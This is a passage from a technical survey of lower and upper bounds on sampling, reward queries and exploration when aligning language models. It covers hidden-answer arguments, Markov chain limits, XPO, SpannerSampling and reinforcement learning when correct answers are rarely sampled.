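3. Wrong answers give no information about the right one.
4. The method has to work on every problem in a class.

All four conditions hold for someone guessing the key to an electronic lock, if the key was randomly generated and the lock does not react to wrong guesses. A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. At a trillion guesses per second, testing half of them would take about 5 × 10^18 years. Most language model tasks do not meet all four conditions.

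The key-guessing comparison assumes that the person can learn about the key only by trying keys. A hint, a worked solution or knowledge of the rule would break this assumption, as in the task where c is always the forbidden letter. The hidden-answer proof doesn't need the assumption, since it already allows the method to submit answers of its own. The assumption matters when the base model is biased against the correct answer. Suppose a random string of 20 bits is correct, but the base model writes a 1 with probability 0.99 at each position. A typical correct string has ten zeros, so its base probability is about 10^−20, and finding it by sampling takes about 10^20 draws. Listing all the strings of 20 bits takes about a million tries. So 1/p is the number of draws needed when relying on the base model, which can be far more than the number of tries the task itself requires.

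When only complete answers are checked, a 64-bit key with one wrong bit fails in the same way as a key with all 64 wrong. If the lock clicked after each correct bit, anyone could open it in minutes. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that writes D random bits, one per call, when only the string of D zeros is correct. Drawing whole strings until one is correct takes 2^D · D calls on average. If a perfect checker examines each bit as it is drawn, and only wrong bits are redrawn, the average falls to 2D. For 100 bits, that is 200 calls instead of about 10^32. Real checkers of partial answers make mistakes, which can add up over a long answer.

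The proof requires only that all wrong answers get the same score, which is slightly weaker than requiring that they give no information. Graded rewards break this premise. For example, if the score is the number of bits, out of 100, that match a hidden string, we can start from any string, flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that raises the score. This finds the hidden string in at most 101 tries.

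Random draws would do almost as well in this example. Each score gives one linear equation in the 100 unknown bits, and 100 random strings nearly always give enough equations to solve for all of them. But the method must then be able to write down the solution. The best of 100 draws typically matches only about 62 bits. A method that can only return one of its draws needs about 2^100 of them to return the hidden string. Partial credit therefore helps most when a method can also construct or modify answers.

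For any single problem that has a solution, some program prints that solution without trying any others. A lower bound can therefore apply only to a method that must handle a whole class of problems. For the lock, the class contains every possible key, all equally likely. Codes that people choose themselves are more predictable. If a tenth of people chose 1234, trying it first would open a tenth of the locks.

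Knowing a class of distributions that contains the target can also reduce the number of queries when a method has scores for partial answers. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, assume that these scores are accurate to within a constant factor. Sampling an answer of n tokens then takes about n² queries in general, ignoring logarithmic factors. Fewer are enough if the logarithm of the size of the class grows more slowly than n². Golowich et al. present this as a model of test-time training, which updates a language model's weights using feedback on the problem at hand.

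The hidden-answer proof applies to a hard mathematics or programming problem to the extent that the method has no knowledge beyond what the base model has learned to guide its choice of answers, and gets no feedback before the first success. Such problems have a great deal of structure, but a good base model has already learned much of it, and its success probability p reflects what it has learned.

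### Versions for language models

The hidden-answer proof is about finding one correct answer, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove a version for sampling from the tilted distribution that applies at every level of coverage. They measure accuracy by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In their setting, the base model is uniform over strings of H bits, C is any number up to 2^H, and β is 1/log C. Any method that comes within 1/4 of the tilted distribution on every problem whose coverage coefficient is at most C must evaluate the reward a number of times at least proportional to C.

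For C of at least 100, the proof compares two problems. In one, a random set S containing a share 10/C of all strings has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. Since exp(1/β) equals C,

Z = (10/C) · C + (1 − 10/C) · 1

which is just under 11. No ratio of target to base probability exceeds C/Z, so the coverage coefficient is below C, as the theorem requires. In the other problem every reward is 0, and the target is the base model itself.

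Each evaluation finds a string in S with probability at most 10/C, so C/40 evaluations find one with probability at most 1/4. Unless the method finds one, the two problems look identical, so for at least one choice of S its output distributions on the two problems are within 1/4 of each other. The two target distributions are at least 0.8 apart, because the tilted distribution gives S a probability above 0.9 and the base model gives it at most 0.1. The outputs therefore cannot both be within 1/4 of their targets, since the targets would then be at most 3/4 apart. A method that always gets within 1/4 of its target must make more than C/40 evaluations.

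When C is 10^12, the bound requires at least 25 billion evaluations. Rejection sampling needs about C draws, up to a logarithmic factor, so no method can do much better across this whole class. The bound also holds for methods that only have to bring the penalised objective J within β/8 of its maximum, because any distribution that nearly maximises J is close to the target. Foster and colleagues prove a related bound for reinforcement learning with exploration.

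Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, allow methods more powerful than sampling-only ones. An answer has T steps. After any partial answer, the method can draw the next step from the base model as many times as needed, and it can score the partial answer with a reward model. This score rises or falls by a factor of at most L from one step to the next. The target distribution weights each complete answer by its base probability times its final score.

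They also impose a "no-guess" condition: before a method outputs an answer, it must have queried the base model at every step along that answer. They then prove that any method which always comes within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the target takes time at least proportional to

L^(2T/3)

In the proof, the base model picks uniformly among L options at each step, and one opening of 2T/3 steps is special. The score stays constant during the opening. At each later step, it is multiplied by L if the answer began with the special opening and divided by L otherwise. Only a fraction L^(−2T/3) of the base model's answers have the special opening, but their final scores are L^(2T/3) times as high as those of other answers. The two factors cancel, so answers with the special opening have a little over half of the probability under the target distribution.

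A method within 1/3 of the target must therefore output the special opening with probability above 1/6. It can output that opening only after visiting it, by the no-guess condition, and it must visit at least L^(2T/3)/6 openings to find it often enough, by the hidden-answer argument. For L = 2 and T = 60, that is about 180 billion openings. The coverage coefficient C in this construction is about L^(2T/3)/2, so the bound is again a constant fraction of C.

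The argument works only if scoring an answer counts as a visit to its opening, as sampling from that opening does. Otherwise a method could find the special opening by scoring answers with the reward model, and then visit only that opening. The no-guess condition matters less here, because one untested guess would raise the chance of success by at most L^(−2T/3).

The method can score partial answers, and these scores can help enormously if they separate good openings from bad ones early on. In the theorem's proof, however, the scores contain no information until two-thirds of the answer is complete, and by then the method has already had to choose the opening. The theorem thus shows that limiting how fast scores can change is not enough to make them helpful.

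The uncertainty can also be about the base model instead of the reward. In a task that Botta and colleagues construct, the method must produce a D-bit string that has an even number of ones and that the base model can produce. The base model picks the first D − 1 bits by coin flip. It then picks the last bit to make the number of ones odd, unless the first D − 1 bits match a single hidden sequence, in which case it makes the number even. Exactly one string therefore meets both requirements.

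The method can call the model after any opening. Calls after shorter openings return coin flips, which give no information about the hidden opening, and a call after D − 1 bits tests only that opening. Botta and colleagues state that any method needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average. This is about twice too high, because trying the openings in random order finds the hidden one after about half of them on average, but the number of calls still grows exponentially with D.

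This example depends heavily on the requirement that the base model can produce the string. Without it, anyone could solve the task immediately with a string of zeros, which has an even number of ones. Softmax models can produce every string, so for them the requirement would have to be a minimum probability. Botta and colleagues defend the example by arguing that language models often behave unpredictably on unlikely text, which long answers are more likely to contain.

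### When the checker's code is available

All of these results count queries, meaning scored answers or calls to the model. They allow unlimited computation between queries and don't rely on unproved assumptions. But they treat the reward as a black box, while a method could read the code of a reward program such as a proof checker or a set of program tests.

Suppose a logical formula has n true-or-false variables, the base model sets each one by coin flip, and the reward is 1 if the formula comes out true. The target is then the uniform distribution over the settings that satisfy the formula. If we could sample from this target quickly, even roughly, we could also quickly find out whether any such setting exists. We would run the sampler a few times and check each output. If any output satisfies the formula, a solution exists, and if none does, the formula almost certainly has no solution.

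The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a formula has a solution. It is NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, reduces to it. A fast method for sampling the target of every formula would therefore imply that P = NP, meaning that a computer could also solve all of these problems in polynomial time. If the method used random numbers, it would imply that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which would be almost as surprising. Botta and colleagues prove the same kind of result with the knapsack problem, which is to pick some of D given whole numbers so that they add up to a given total.

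Finding a proof of limited length that a proof checker accepts is NP-complete too. So the checker's source code doesn't provide a fast way to find proofs in general, unless P = NP.

Most researchers expect P and NP to differ, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about computing with additions and multiplications. Complexity theorists had long regarded the analogue as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, but proving it does not settle the main problem.

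A bound on queries and a bound on running time are different kinds of limit:

| | Black-box scorer | Checker with readable code |
|---|---|---|
| What the bound limits | Number of scored answers | Running time |
| Size of the bound | About 1/p | More than any polynomial in n |
| Unproved assumption | None | P ≠ NP |
| With unlimited computation between tries | Still about 1/p | One try is enough |

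Given enough time, a method that can read the formula can work out a solution without scoring anything, so the bound of 1/p tries no longer applies, even though p is just as small. In the simplest case, the formula requires all of its 100 variables to be true. The base model satisfies it with probability 2^−100, but anyone who reads the formula can see the solution at once.

Wrong answers are also informative for harder formulas. In a common form of the problem, the formula is a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and all the conditions must hold. If a setting of the variables fails, we can find a condition it violates, and at least one of that condition's three variables must be wrong. Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm starts from a random setting, repeatedly picks a violated condition and flips one of its three variables at random, and starts again after 3n flips, where n is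 the number of variables. It needs roughly (4/3)^n starts, which is still exponential, but for 100 variables this is about 3 × 10^12, compared with 10^30 possible settings.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances of a problem at each size. Satisfiability solvers often handle formulas with many thousands of variables, because formulas from engineering tend to have structure that the solvers can exploit. Even for the hardest formulas, P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial running times. A running time like n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n, would still be possible. To conclude that the running time must be exponential, we need a stronger assumption, such as the exponential time hypothesis.

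Encryption programs are usually public, so an attacker who has a message and its encrypted version can study the program and test keys without anyone's help. The time needed to find the key protects the encryption, and a practical algorithm showing that P = NP would remove that protection. This is why Basu and Sabin (2026) warn, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that solving P versus NP could put bank transactions at risk.

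### Do Markov chains escape the bound?

Markov chain methods seem to offer a way round the bound on queries. They don't draw each answer independently but repeatedly modify the current one. In the Metropolis–Hastings method, which Zhu and Lu use to correct errors in guided generation, each step proposes a change from the current answer x to a new answer y and accepts it with probability

min( 1, [ π*(y) · q(y, x) ] / [ π*(x) · q(x, y) ] )

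Here q(x, y) is the probability of proposing y from x. The unknown constant Z appears in both π*(y) and π*(x), so it cancels. If the proposals can eventually lead from any answer to any other, the chain in the long run visits answers in proportion to π*.

Such chains can be much faster than independent draws. In the earlier task where the reward is the fraction of ones in a string of 100 bits, exact rejection sampling takes about 3 × 10^16 draws. The Gibbs sampler, a close relative of Metropolis–Hastings, picks a bit at random and redraws it from its target distribution given the other bits. Because the bits are independent under the target, the string is an exact sample once every bit has been redrawn. This takes 519 steps on average, and each step requires scoring only one new string.

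The Gibbs sampler is fast on this task because changing a single bit changes the reward. When one answer is correct and all the others score 0, every wrong answer gets the same reward, so the reward cannot guide the sampler. With symmetric proposals, where q(x, y) = q(y, x), the chain accepts every proposed move from one wrong answer to another and so moves among them at random. Each step tests at most one new answer, so the hidden-answer proof applies, and the chance of success within Q steps is at most about Q/M.

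We can see the same limit in the way the chain moves. Suppose it is equally likely to be at any of the M − 1 wrong answers. Its chance of moving to the correct answer y° in the next step is

(1/(M − 1)) · Σ q(x, y°) ≤ 1/(M − 1)

where the sum is over the wrong answers x. By symmetry the sum equals the total probability of proposing a wrong answer from y°, which is at most 1. It makes no difference whether the proposals are small changes or large ones. If the chain flips one bit of a 100-bit string at a time, only 100 strings are next to the correct one, and each leads to it with probability 1/100. If the chain proposes a completely new string each time, every string leads to the correct one, but only with probability 2^−100. Rohatgi and colleagues use a standard measure of such bottlenecks, called conductance, which is the smallest chance of leaving any set of answers that holds at most half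 of the target's probability.

The problem is worse if the target is the base model restricted to correct answers. Every wrong answer then has a target probability of zero, so the acceptance formula becomes 0/0 for moves between wrong answers. This leaves the chain without a defined acceptance rule until it reaches a correct answer by some other means.

After the first success, a chain can still find more correct answers with far fewer draws than independent sampling. Suppose a string of 100 bits is correct whenever its first 40 bits match a hidden opening. Independent sampling takes about 10^12 draws to find each correct string. A chain that starts from a correct string can keep the opening and change the other 60 bits to produce many more.

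A chain can also follow a signal other than the reward. Power sampling, for instance, favours answers with a high probability under the base model. This probability varies among wrong answers, but following it leads towards correct answers only if they tend to be more probable than wrong ones.

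## Data cost and computing cost of exploration

The hidden-answer proof applies when every wrong answer gets the same score, but many rewards have more structure. In the earlier task of matching a hidden 100-bit string, for example, about 100 scored strings are enough to identify the hidden one. Foster and colleagues ask whether known structure of this kind removes the need for coverage.

The data cost of exploration is the number of rewards a method requests, and the computing cost is the number of answers it samples. A reward may take an expert's time or a slow run of a proof checker, while a sample requires only running the model. Known structure can make the data cost independent of coverage, but the number of samples must still grow with the coverage coefficient C.

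### Linear rewards and sampling oracles

In their setting, d numbers called features describe each answer. They form a vector φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights θ*:

r(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y)

Any other choice of weights θ also defines a reward, and tilting the base model by that reward gives a linear softmax policy. (A policy, in reinforcement learning, is a rule for choosing answers, here a distribution over answers to each prompt.)

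π_θ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( θ · φ(x, y) / β ) / Z_θ(x)

Z_θ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting distribution is the base model when θ = 0 and the tilted distribution π* when θ = θ*, so finding π* only requires finding the d weights in θ*.

A method gets answers from a sampling oracle, which it can call any number of times. The weak oracle takes a prompt and returns an answer drawn from the base model, along with that answer's features. The strong oracle also takes a θ and draws the answer from π_θ instead. With either oracle, the method gets an answer's features only when the oracle returns that answer. The strong oracle is a generous assumption, because sampling from a tilted policy takes sampling-only methods a lot of computation.

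### Passive and active exploration

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons between pairs of answers. In online DPO, the pairs come from the model being trained. The version that Foster and colleagues study uses numerical rewards. In each round it draws two answers from the current policy, requests their rewards, and chooses the θ that minimises the sum over all pairs so far of

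[ θ · (φ(x, y_1) − φ(x, y_2)) − (r_1 − r_2) ]²

The fit is an ordinary least squares problem, which is easy to solve. But the exploration is passive because the method only scores answers that the current policy produces. If good answers are rare under the base model, the first rounds contain none, so nothing in the data moves the fit towards them.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that online DPO can need a number of rounds exponential in 1/β even when there are only two possible answers. For any β below about 0.087, there is a base model with which online DPO can run for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds without coming within 1/8 of the best value of the objective. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. Foster and colleagues state the general result as a lower bound of about C on the amount of data needed.

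Xie and colleagues' own method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO objective:

α · Σ log π_θ(y_i)

The y_i are answers drawn from the base model in earlier rounds, and α > 0 sets the strength of the term. Since XPO minimises the objective, the new term favours policies that move probability away from the base model's usual answers. The data on scored answers hold it back wherever they show that such a move would lower the reward. For linear softmax policies with numerical rewards, the data cost is then about

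d² / ε²

where ε is the permitted shortfall in the objective. C does not appear. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000 rewards, ignoring constants and logarithms, however rare the good answers are.

The difficulty is in the computation. Written out, each term of the bonus is

log π_θ(y_i) = log π_ref(y_i) + θ · φ(y_i)/β − log Z_θ

so making the bonus small means making Z_θ large, and a very rare answer that nobody has sampled can dominate Z_θ. The term −log Z_θ also makes the objective non-convex, so a gradient method may stop at a poor solution. When Xie and colleagues published XPO, nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm for this minimisation existed.

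### Why the samples are still necessary

Foster and colleagues prove that the computing cost depends on coverage even with the strong oracle. Suppose a method works on every linear problem with rewards between 0 and 1, at most Y possible answers, and a coverage coefficient of at most C. Then either it requests at least Y/8 rewards, or the number of samples it draws is at least proportional to

min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }

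The condition on Y excludes methods that score nearly every possible answer, which is out of the question for text.

The proof uses a problem with a hidden answer y° and a hidden direction θ*. The answer y° is chosen at random and has reward 1, and its feature vector is θ*, a random unit vector. Every other answer has reward 0 and a zero feature vector. The base model produces y° with probability p, the larger of 1/C and exp(−1/(2β)), and otherwise produces a fixed blank answer. Knowing the blank answer's reward and features exactly does not help find θ*.

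That leaves two ways to find y°. The method can draw about 1/p samples from the base model, or it can guess a θ and call the strong oracle, in case π_θ produces y° more often. The tilt multiplies the odds of y° by exp(θ · θ*/β), so a guess raises the odds by more than a factor of e only if θ · θ* exceeds β. When the dimension d is large, a guessed direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to θ*, and the probability that θ · θ* exceeds β is at most exp(−β²d/2).

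For example, with β = 0.02 and d = 125,000, a typical guess changes the odds of y° by about 15 per cent, and the chance that it raises them by more than a factor of e is below one in 70 billion. If C is at least exp(25), or 72 billion, p is also one in 72 billion, so neither route is faster.

The term exp(β²d/2) is in the bound only because the strong oracle allows this search over directions. This term can make the bound very weak. Ignoring constants, the lower bound reaches a million samples only if the problem has at least 21,000 features. A method with only the weak oracle cannot search over θ, so the same proof gives it a bound of about 1/p samples for any number of features.

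The example also shows that exploration can require many samples but very few rewards. A method that draws from the base model and checks the features will detect y° as soon as it appears, because its features aren't zero. After about 1/p samples, the method can then request the reward for y° alone.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues turn this idea into a general algorithm called SpannerSampling. It uses the weak oracle and requests rewards mainly for answers whose features are new. To measure novelty, it keeps a matrix Σ of the feature differences it has already scored. For a pair of answers with feature difference v = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), the uncertainty is

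u(v) = √( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v ), where Σ = λI + (sum of v_i v_iᵀ over scored pairs)

λ is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. After n measurements of the same unit vector, its uncertainty is about 1/√n, whereas a direction never measured has an uncertainty of 1/√λ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw many pairs of answers from the base model. If a pair's uncertainty is above a threshold ν, request both rewards and add the pair to Σ. Otherwise discard it without requesting a reward.
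2. Fit θ by least squares to all the reward differences collected so far.
3. Estimate the reward difference between two answers as θ · v if u(v) is at most ν, and as zero otherwise. This is the truncation step.
4. Draw one answer from the base model and another from the base model tilted by the truncated estimate, using rejection sampling. Request both rewards and go back to step 2.

At the end, the algorithm returns one of the policies from step 4, picked at random.

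The pairs kept in step 1 are the "spanner", and their number is limited regardless of how many pairs the algorithm draws. Each added pair multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + u(v)², which is more than 1 + ν². But because feature vectors have length at most 1, the determinant with n pairs is at most about (λ + 4n/d)^d. The spanner can therefore hold only about d/ν² pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Poor coverage makes the algorithm draw more pairs to find the informative ones, but doesn't increase the number of pairs it scores.

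Truncation limits the computation that rejection sampling needs. Without it, a wrong θ could assign a very large reward to a rare answer with unfamiliar features, and the ratio of the tilted policy to the base model could be far above C. The algorithm sets ν so that the error in θ · v is at most β whenever u(v) is at most ν, which changes exp(r/β) by at most a factor of e. This error can affect both the numerator and Z, which adds a factor of at most e² to the ratio. Truncation removes at most half of the target's probability, which adds a factor of at most 2. The ratio therefore stays below 2e² · C, or about 15C, for most prompts and comparison answers, which is enough for the proof.

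With rewards between 0 and R_max, and leaving out logarithms, the costs for a shortfall of ε are

rewards ≈ (R_max²/β) · d² / min(ε, β)

samples ≈ C · (R_max²/β²) · (rewards)²

| Method | Rewards requested | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least about C | Too many rewards |
| XPO | About d²/ε² | No known efficient way to minimise its objective |
| SpannerSampling | About d²/(β · min(ε, β)) | Samples grow in proportion to C |

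Suppose there are 10 features, R_max = 1, β = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and C is 100 million. The formulas give 40,000 rewards for SpannerSampling and, in the worst case, about 100 million for online DPO. But SpannerSampling would also use 6 × 10^19 samples, which would take two billion years to generate at 1,000 answers per second. Its dependence on C matches the lower bound, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether the other factors can be reduced.

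The policy that SpannerSampling returns uses rejection sampling, so even after training, each new answer takes about C draws from the base model. SpannerSampling needs few rewards to learn which answers are good, but it can still get those answers only by sampling them from the base model.

### Why a better training objective is not enough

XPO changes the training objective and then samples from the trained policy. This is simpler than SpannerSampling and would fit more easily into existing training methods. Foster and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method of this type can match SpannerSampling on all linear problems.

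A method is proper if every answer it scores is a draw from some linear softmax policy π_θ. Online DPO and XPO are proper, and so is any method that picks θ by minimising a loss. SpannerSampling draws from the base model in step 1, but it isn't proper because its choice of which draws to score depends on the draws themselves. The theorem rules out a proper method with both a data cost polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε and a running time polynomial in d, exp(1/β) and 1/ε. (Both may also depend polynomially on the inverse of the permitted failure probability.) SpannerSampling meets both limits, since C is at most exp(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

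The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward. The puzzle has m clauses, each requiring up to k true-or-false variables to have particular values, and the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause becomes an answer. There is also a blank answer, which has base probability 1 − exp(−1/β), and the remaining probability is split equally among the clauses. The features of a clause are +1/k or −1/k for the variables it mentions and 0 for the others, so a θ made of +1s and −1s corresponds to an assignment of values to the variables.

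If θ satisfies a clause that mentions k variables, θ · φ is 1, and the tilt of exp(1/β) exactly cancels the clause's low base probability. If θ gets any of those variables wrong, the clause's weight is smaller by a factor of at least exp(1/(βk)), which is 22,000 when k = 5 and β = 0.02. So π_θ produces the blank answer nearly every time unless θ already satisfies a good share of the clauses. Blank answers give a proper method no information, and it can't get other answers with a reasonable amount of data unless it already has a good solution to the puzzle.

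To make this a proof, Foster and colleagues run the supposed fast method on a puzzle and report a reward of zero for every answer. Zero is the correct reward for the blank answer. If the method ever tries a θ that often produces other answers, the signs of θ give a good assignment. If it never does, the zeros were almost certainly all correct, so the method's final policy must be close to the target and also gives a good assignment. Either way, the method would approximately solve the puzzle faster than the randomised exponential time hypothesis allows. Under this hypothesis, no randomised algorithm can solve the hardest satisfiability problems in less than exponential time. Assuming only P ≠ NP would not be enough, because β shrinks as the puzzle grows and exp(1/β) then exceeds any polynomial.

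The theorem shows that, under this hypothesis, no efficient implementation of XPO works for all linear softmax policies. It doesn't show that XPO fails on typical problems. In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched other variants of DPO with much less preference data.

### What the results depend on

The lower bound on samples has a weakness when the method has the strong oracle. This oracle returns features but not probabilities, and real language models provide both. In the problem with the hidden direction, the probability of the blank answer under π_θ is

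(1 − p) / ( 1 − p + p · exp(θ · θ*/β) )

A method that could read this number to enough decimal places could calculate θ · θ*. About d such readings would reveal θ*, and the strong oracle would then produce y° almost immediately. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities may provide extra information and that lower bounds may be harder to prove for methods that can see them. The bound for the weak oracle is less vulnerable to this problem because the base model's probabilities here do not depend on θ*. The theorem about proper methods holds even if the strong oracle reports probabilities.

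The construction would also be easy to solve with an optimiser that, given any θ, returns the answer y with the largest θ · φ(x, y). Only y° has non-zero features, so it is the best answer for either θ or −θ, and two calls would find it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents a related algorithm, SpannerIGW, which relies on different computational oracles, and reports experiments with thousands to millions of possible actions. For free text, though, finding the highest-scoring answer is usually the problem we are trying to solve.

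The hidden-direction problem is also a worst case because ordinary answers have no informative features. In the bit-matching task, ordinary answers do have informative features, so a method with the strong oracle could learn θ* and then immediately sample from π*. With the weak oracle, it would still have to keep sampling until it drew a good string. Foster and colleagues also show that exploring one step at a time can replace C with step-level coverage, under a further assumption about the target.

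The upper bounds depend more heavily on linearity. Fixed features describe a network reasonably well when training changes only the last layer, but most training changes the other layers too. Even with fixed features, tilting whole answers generally gives a distribution that a linear softmax over next tokens cannot represent. The strong oracle is therefore unrealistic for language models, but SpannerSampling needs only the weak one. Foster and colleagues consider the extension to non-linear models perhaps the most important open question. The lower bounds carry over more easily, since a method for a broader class of problems must also handle the linear ones.

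### Extensions and a counterargument

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested the same measure of novelty on real models in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. They drew a large pool of answers and represented each one by the average of the network's last-layer activations, compressed to 512 numbers. Starting from a random answer, they repeatedly picked the one with the highest uncertainty given those already chosen, and sent only the chosen answers to the verifier. With Qwen-2.5-14b-Instruct, this improved verifier efficiency by more than 50 per cent over random sampling on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. Tuyls and colleagues point out that the method saves calls to the verifier but not computation, because the model still has to generate the whole pool.

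*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that deliberate exploration may be unnecessary. It proves that if a method just follows its current estimates, its total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T, because the KL penalty bounds the probability ratio between every possible target and the base model. But that bound can be as large as exp(R_max/β), which is constant only if β is fixed. The result is compatible with Xie and colleagues' two-answer example if the factor multiplying log T grows exponentially as β shrinks.

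*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends exploration bonuses to problems with constraints, and the amount of data it needs again does not depend on how well the existing data cover the target. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, drop the linear features and instead assume a pass-or-fail reward from a known class of functions and a base model that gives a correct answer with probability at least γ on essentially every prompt. As with best-of-N, about (1/γ) · log(1/ε) draws then include a correct answer with probability 1 − ε.

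Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite number of examples is enough to learn to recognise the correct answer among those draws exactly when what they call the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of answer pairs such that, whichever answer in each pair is treated as the correct one, some reward function in the class marks that answer correct and the other incorrect in every pair. However, each of their training examples contains as many labelled answers as the method draws at test time, so poor coverage increases the number of labels as well as the number of samples. SpannerSampling avoids the extra labels by choosing which answers to score.

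## Reinforcement learning when correct answers are hardly ever sampled

Best-of-N and SpannerSampling keep drawing from the base model, so when its coverage is poor, they need many samples for every answer. Reinforcement learning changes the model. The first correct answers still have to come from the base model, but each one found makes further correct answers more likely, so the number of samples needed per correct answer can fall as training goes on.

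### A batch with no correct answer

Let π_θ be the model with weights θ, which starts out equal to the base model. Since ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y), the gradient of the expected reward is

∇ Σ π_θ(y) · r(y) = Σ π_θ(y) · r(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y)

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the model. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, estimates it from a batch of n sampled answers:

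gradient estimate = (1/n) · Σ r(y_i) · ∇ log π_θ(y_i)

With a pass-or-fail reward, every wrong answer contributes zero to this sum. If the whole batch is wrong, the estimate is exactly zero and the weights don't change. When the success probability p is one in a million and each batch has 1,000 answers, this happens in about 999 steps out of 1,000. A KL penalty doesn't help, because its gradient is also zero while the model still equals the base model.

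Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the same fact differently in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. With a 0/1 reward and no penalty, the policy-gradient loss is the supervised loss on the correct answers in the batch, except that the model has to sample those answers itself. *QuestA* (2025) proves that if the model's chance of solving each question is below δ, training on about 1/δ samples has a constant probability of never updating the model. With exactly 1/δ samples, that probability is at least about 37 per cent.

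GRPO, a popular variant, draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, every difference is zero. Subtracting a fixed number from all rewards instead would give wrong answers negative rewards, so the update would make them less likely. But this doesn't change the average update over batches, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so Σ π_θ(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y) is zero. If wrong answers contain no information about the right one, the update can only rule out the answers already tried.

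Larger batches would not remove the problem either. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. The exact gradient for an answer's score is then

π_θ(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

For a single correct answer, this equals p(1 − p). Even with the exact gradient at every step, a step size of 1 takes about 1/p steps to raise p to one half, or about a million steps if p starts at one in a million.

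### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu calculate the cost of a complete training run for the linear models in their pre-training results. Each prompt has one correct answer of H tokens, with k choices per token, and a margin γ separates the correct next token from the wrong ones. Their method handles each new prompt as follows:

1. Draw one answer from the current model and check it.
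2. If it is wrong, draw up to m more answers, half from the base model and half by uniform guessing, and stop at the first correct one.
3. Take a gradient step towards the correct answer, if there is one.

Suppose the base model gives the correct answer with probability at least α. Then, ignoring logarithms, the number of reward queries needed to bring the error down to ε is about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

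Training uses about 1/(γ²ε) prompts, and most of them need only one query because the current model already answers them correctly. The model makes only about 1/γ² mistakes, and each one starts a search that takes about 1/α queries. With γ = 0.1, α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the total is about 110,000 queries. If the method could check only one answer per prompt, the total would be about 1/(γ²ε) times 1/α, or ten million.

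This query count applies to prompts that the base model covers. For the average error over all prompts, α becomes the likelihood quantile at about ε, since the method is allowed to fail on a fraction ε of prompts. Suppose k = 10 and H = 100, and the base model has a success probability of at least 0.001 on 99 per cent of prompts and succeeds at the rate of random guessing on the rest. Reducing the error to 2 per cent takes about 105,000 queries. Reducing it to 0.5 per cent requires solving some of the remaining prompts, and the formula then gives k^H/γ², or 10^102 queries.

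Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base-model barrier. Their pre-training result shows that the problem is more serious, because the share of prompts on which the pre-trained model does no better than guessing can be roughly as large as the model's error. So in the worst case, training with rewards for complete answers can't reduce the overall error much further with a reasonable number of samples.

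They also prove that no cleverer algorithm avoids this. For any α between k^−H and ½, they construct a base model whose likelihood quantile is α down to some level ε* and k^−H below it. With this base model, every method needs at least about

1 / (γ² · likelihood quantile at ε)

reward queries, and at least about 1/(γ²ε) prompts. The method may choose any answers to check, and may check many per prompt. The proof does require a margin below 1/H, so for answers of 100 tokens γ must be below 0.01.

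The bound also counts queries to a reward model that the method has learned itself. Learning such a model can require only polynomially many scored answers in H, but finding the answers it scores highly can still take exponentially many queries. Foster and colleagues found the same difference between the amounts of data and computation required.

In an experiment with linear models, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu used answers of 128 tokens and prompts from 32 clusters. On four of the clusters, the base model's chance of a correct answer was below 10^−12. Training took 4,000 steps of 1,024 prompts each, or about half a million answers on those four clusters, and the expected number of correct answers among them was less than one millionth. Training with rewards for complete answers did not improve the model on any of the four.

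Their estimates for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, which are their evidence from real models, are much weaker support. At higher values of ε, the post-trained model had a larger likelihood quantile than the base model. They interpret the zeros at low ε as a sign that post-training failed to extend the model's support. However, they drew only 64 answers per problem. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will produce no correct answer in 64 tries more than half the time, so ordinary sampling with more tries may easily solve some of the problems that had no correct answers.

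### Rewards for every token

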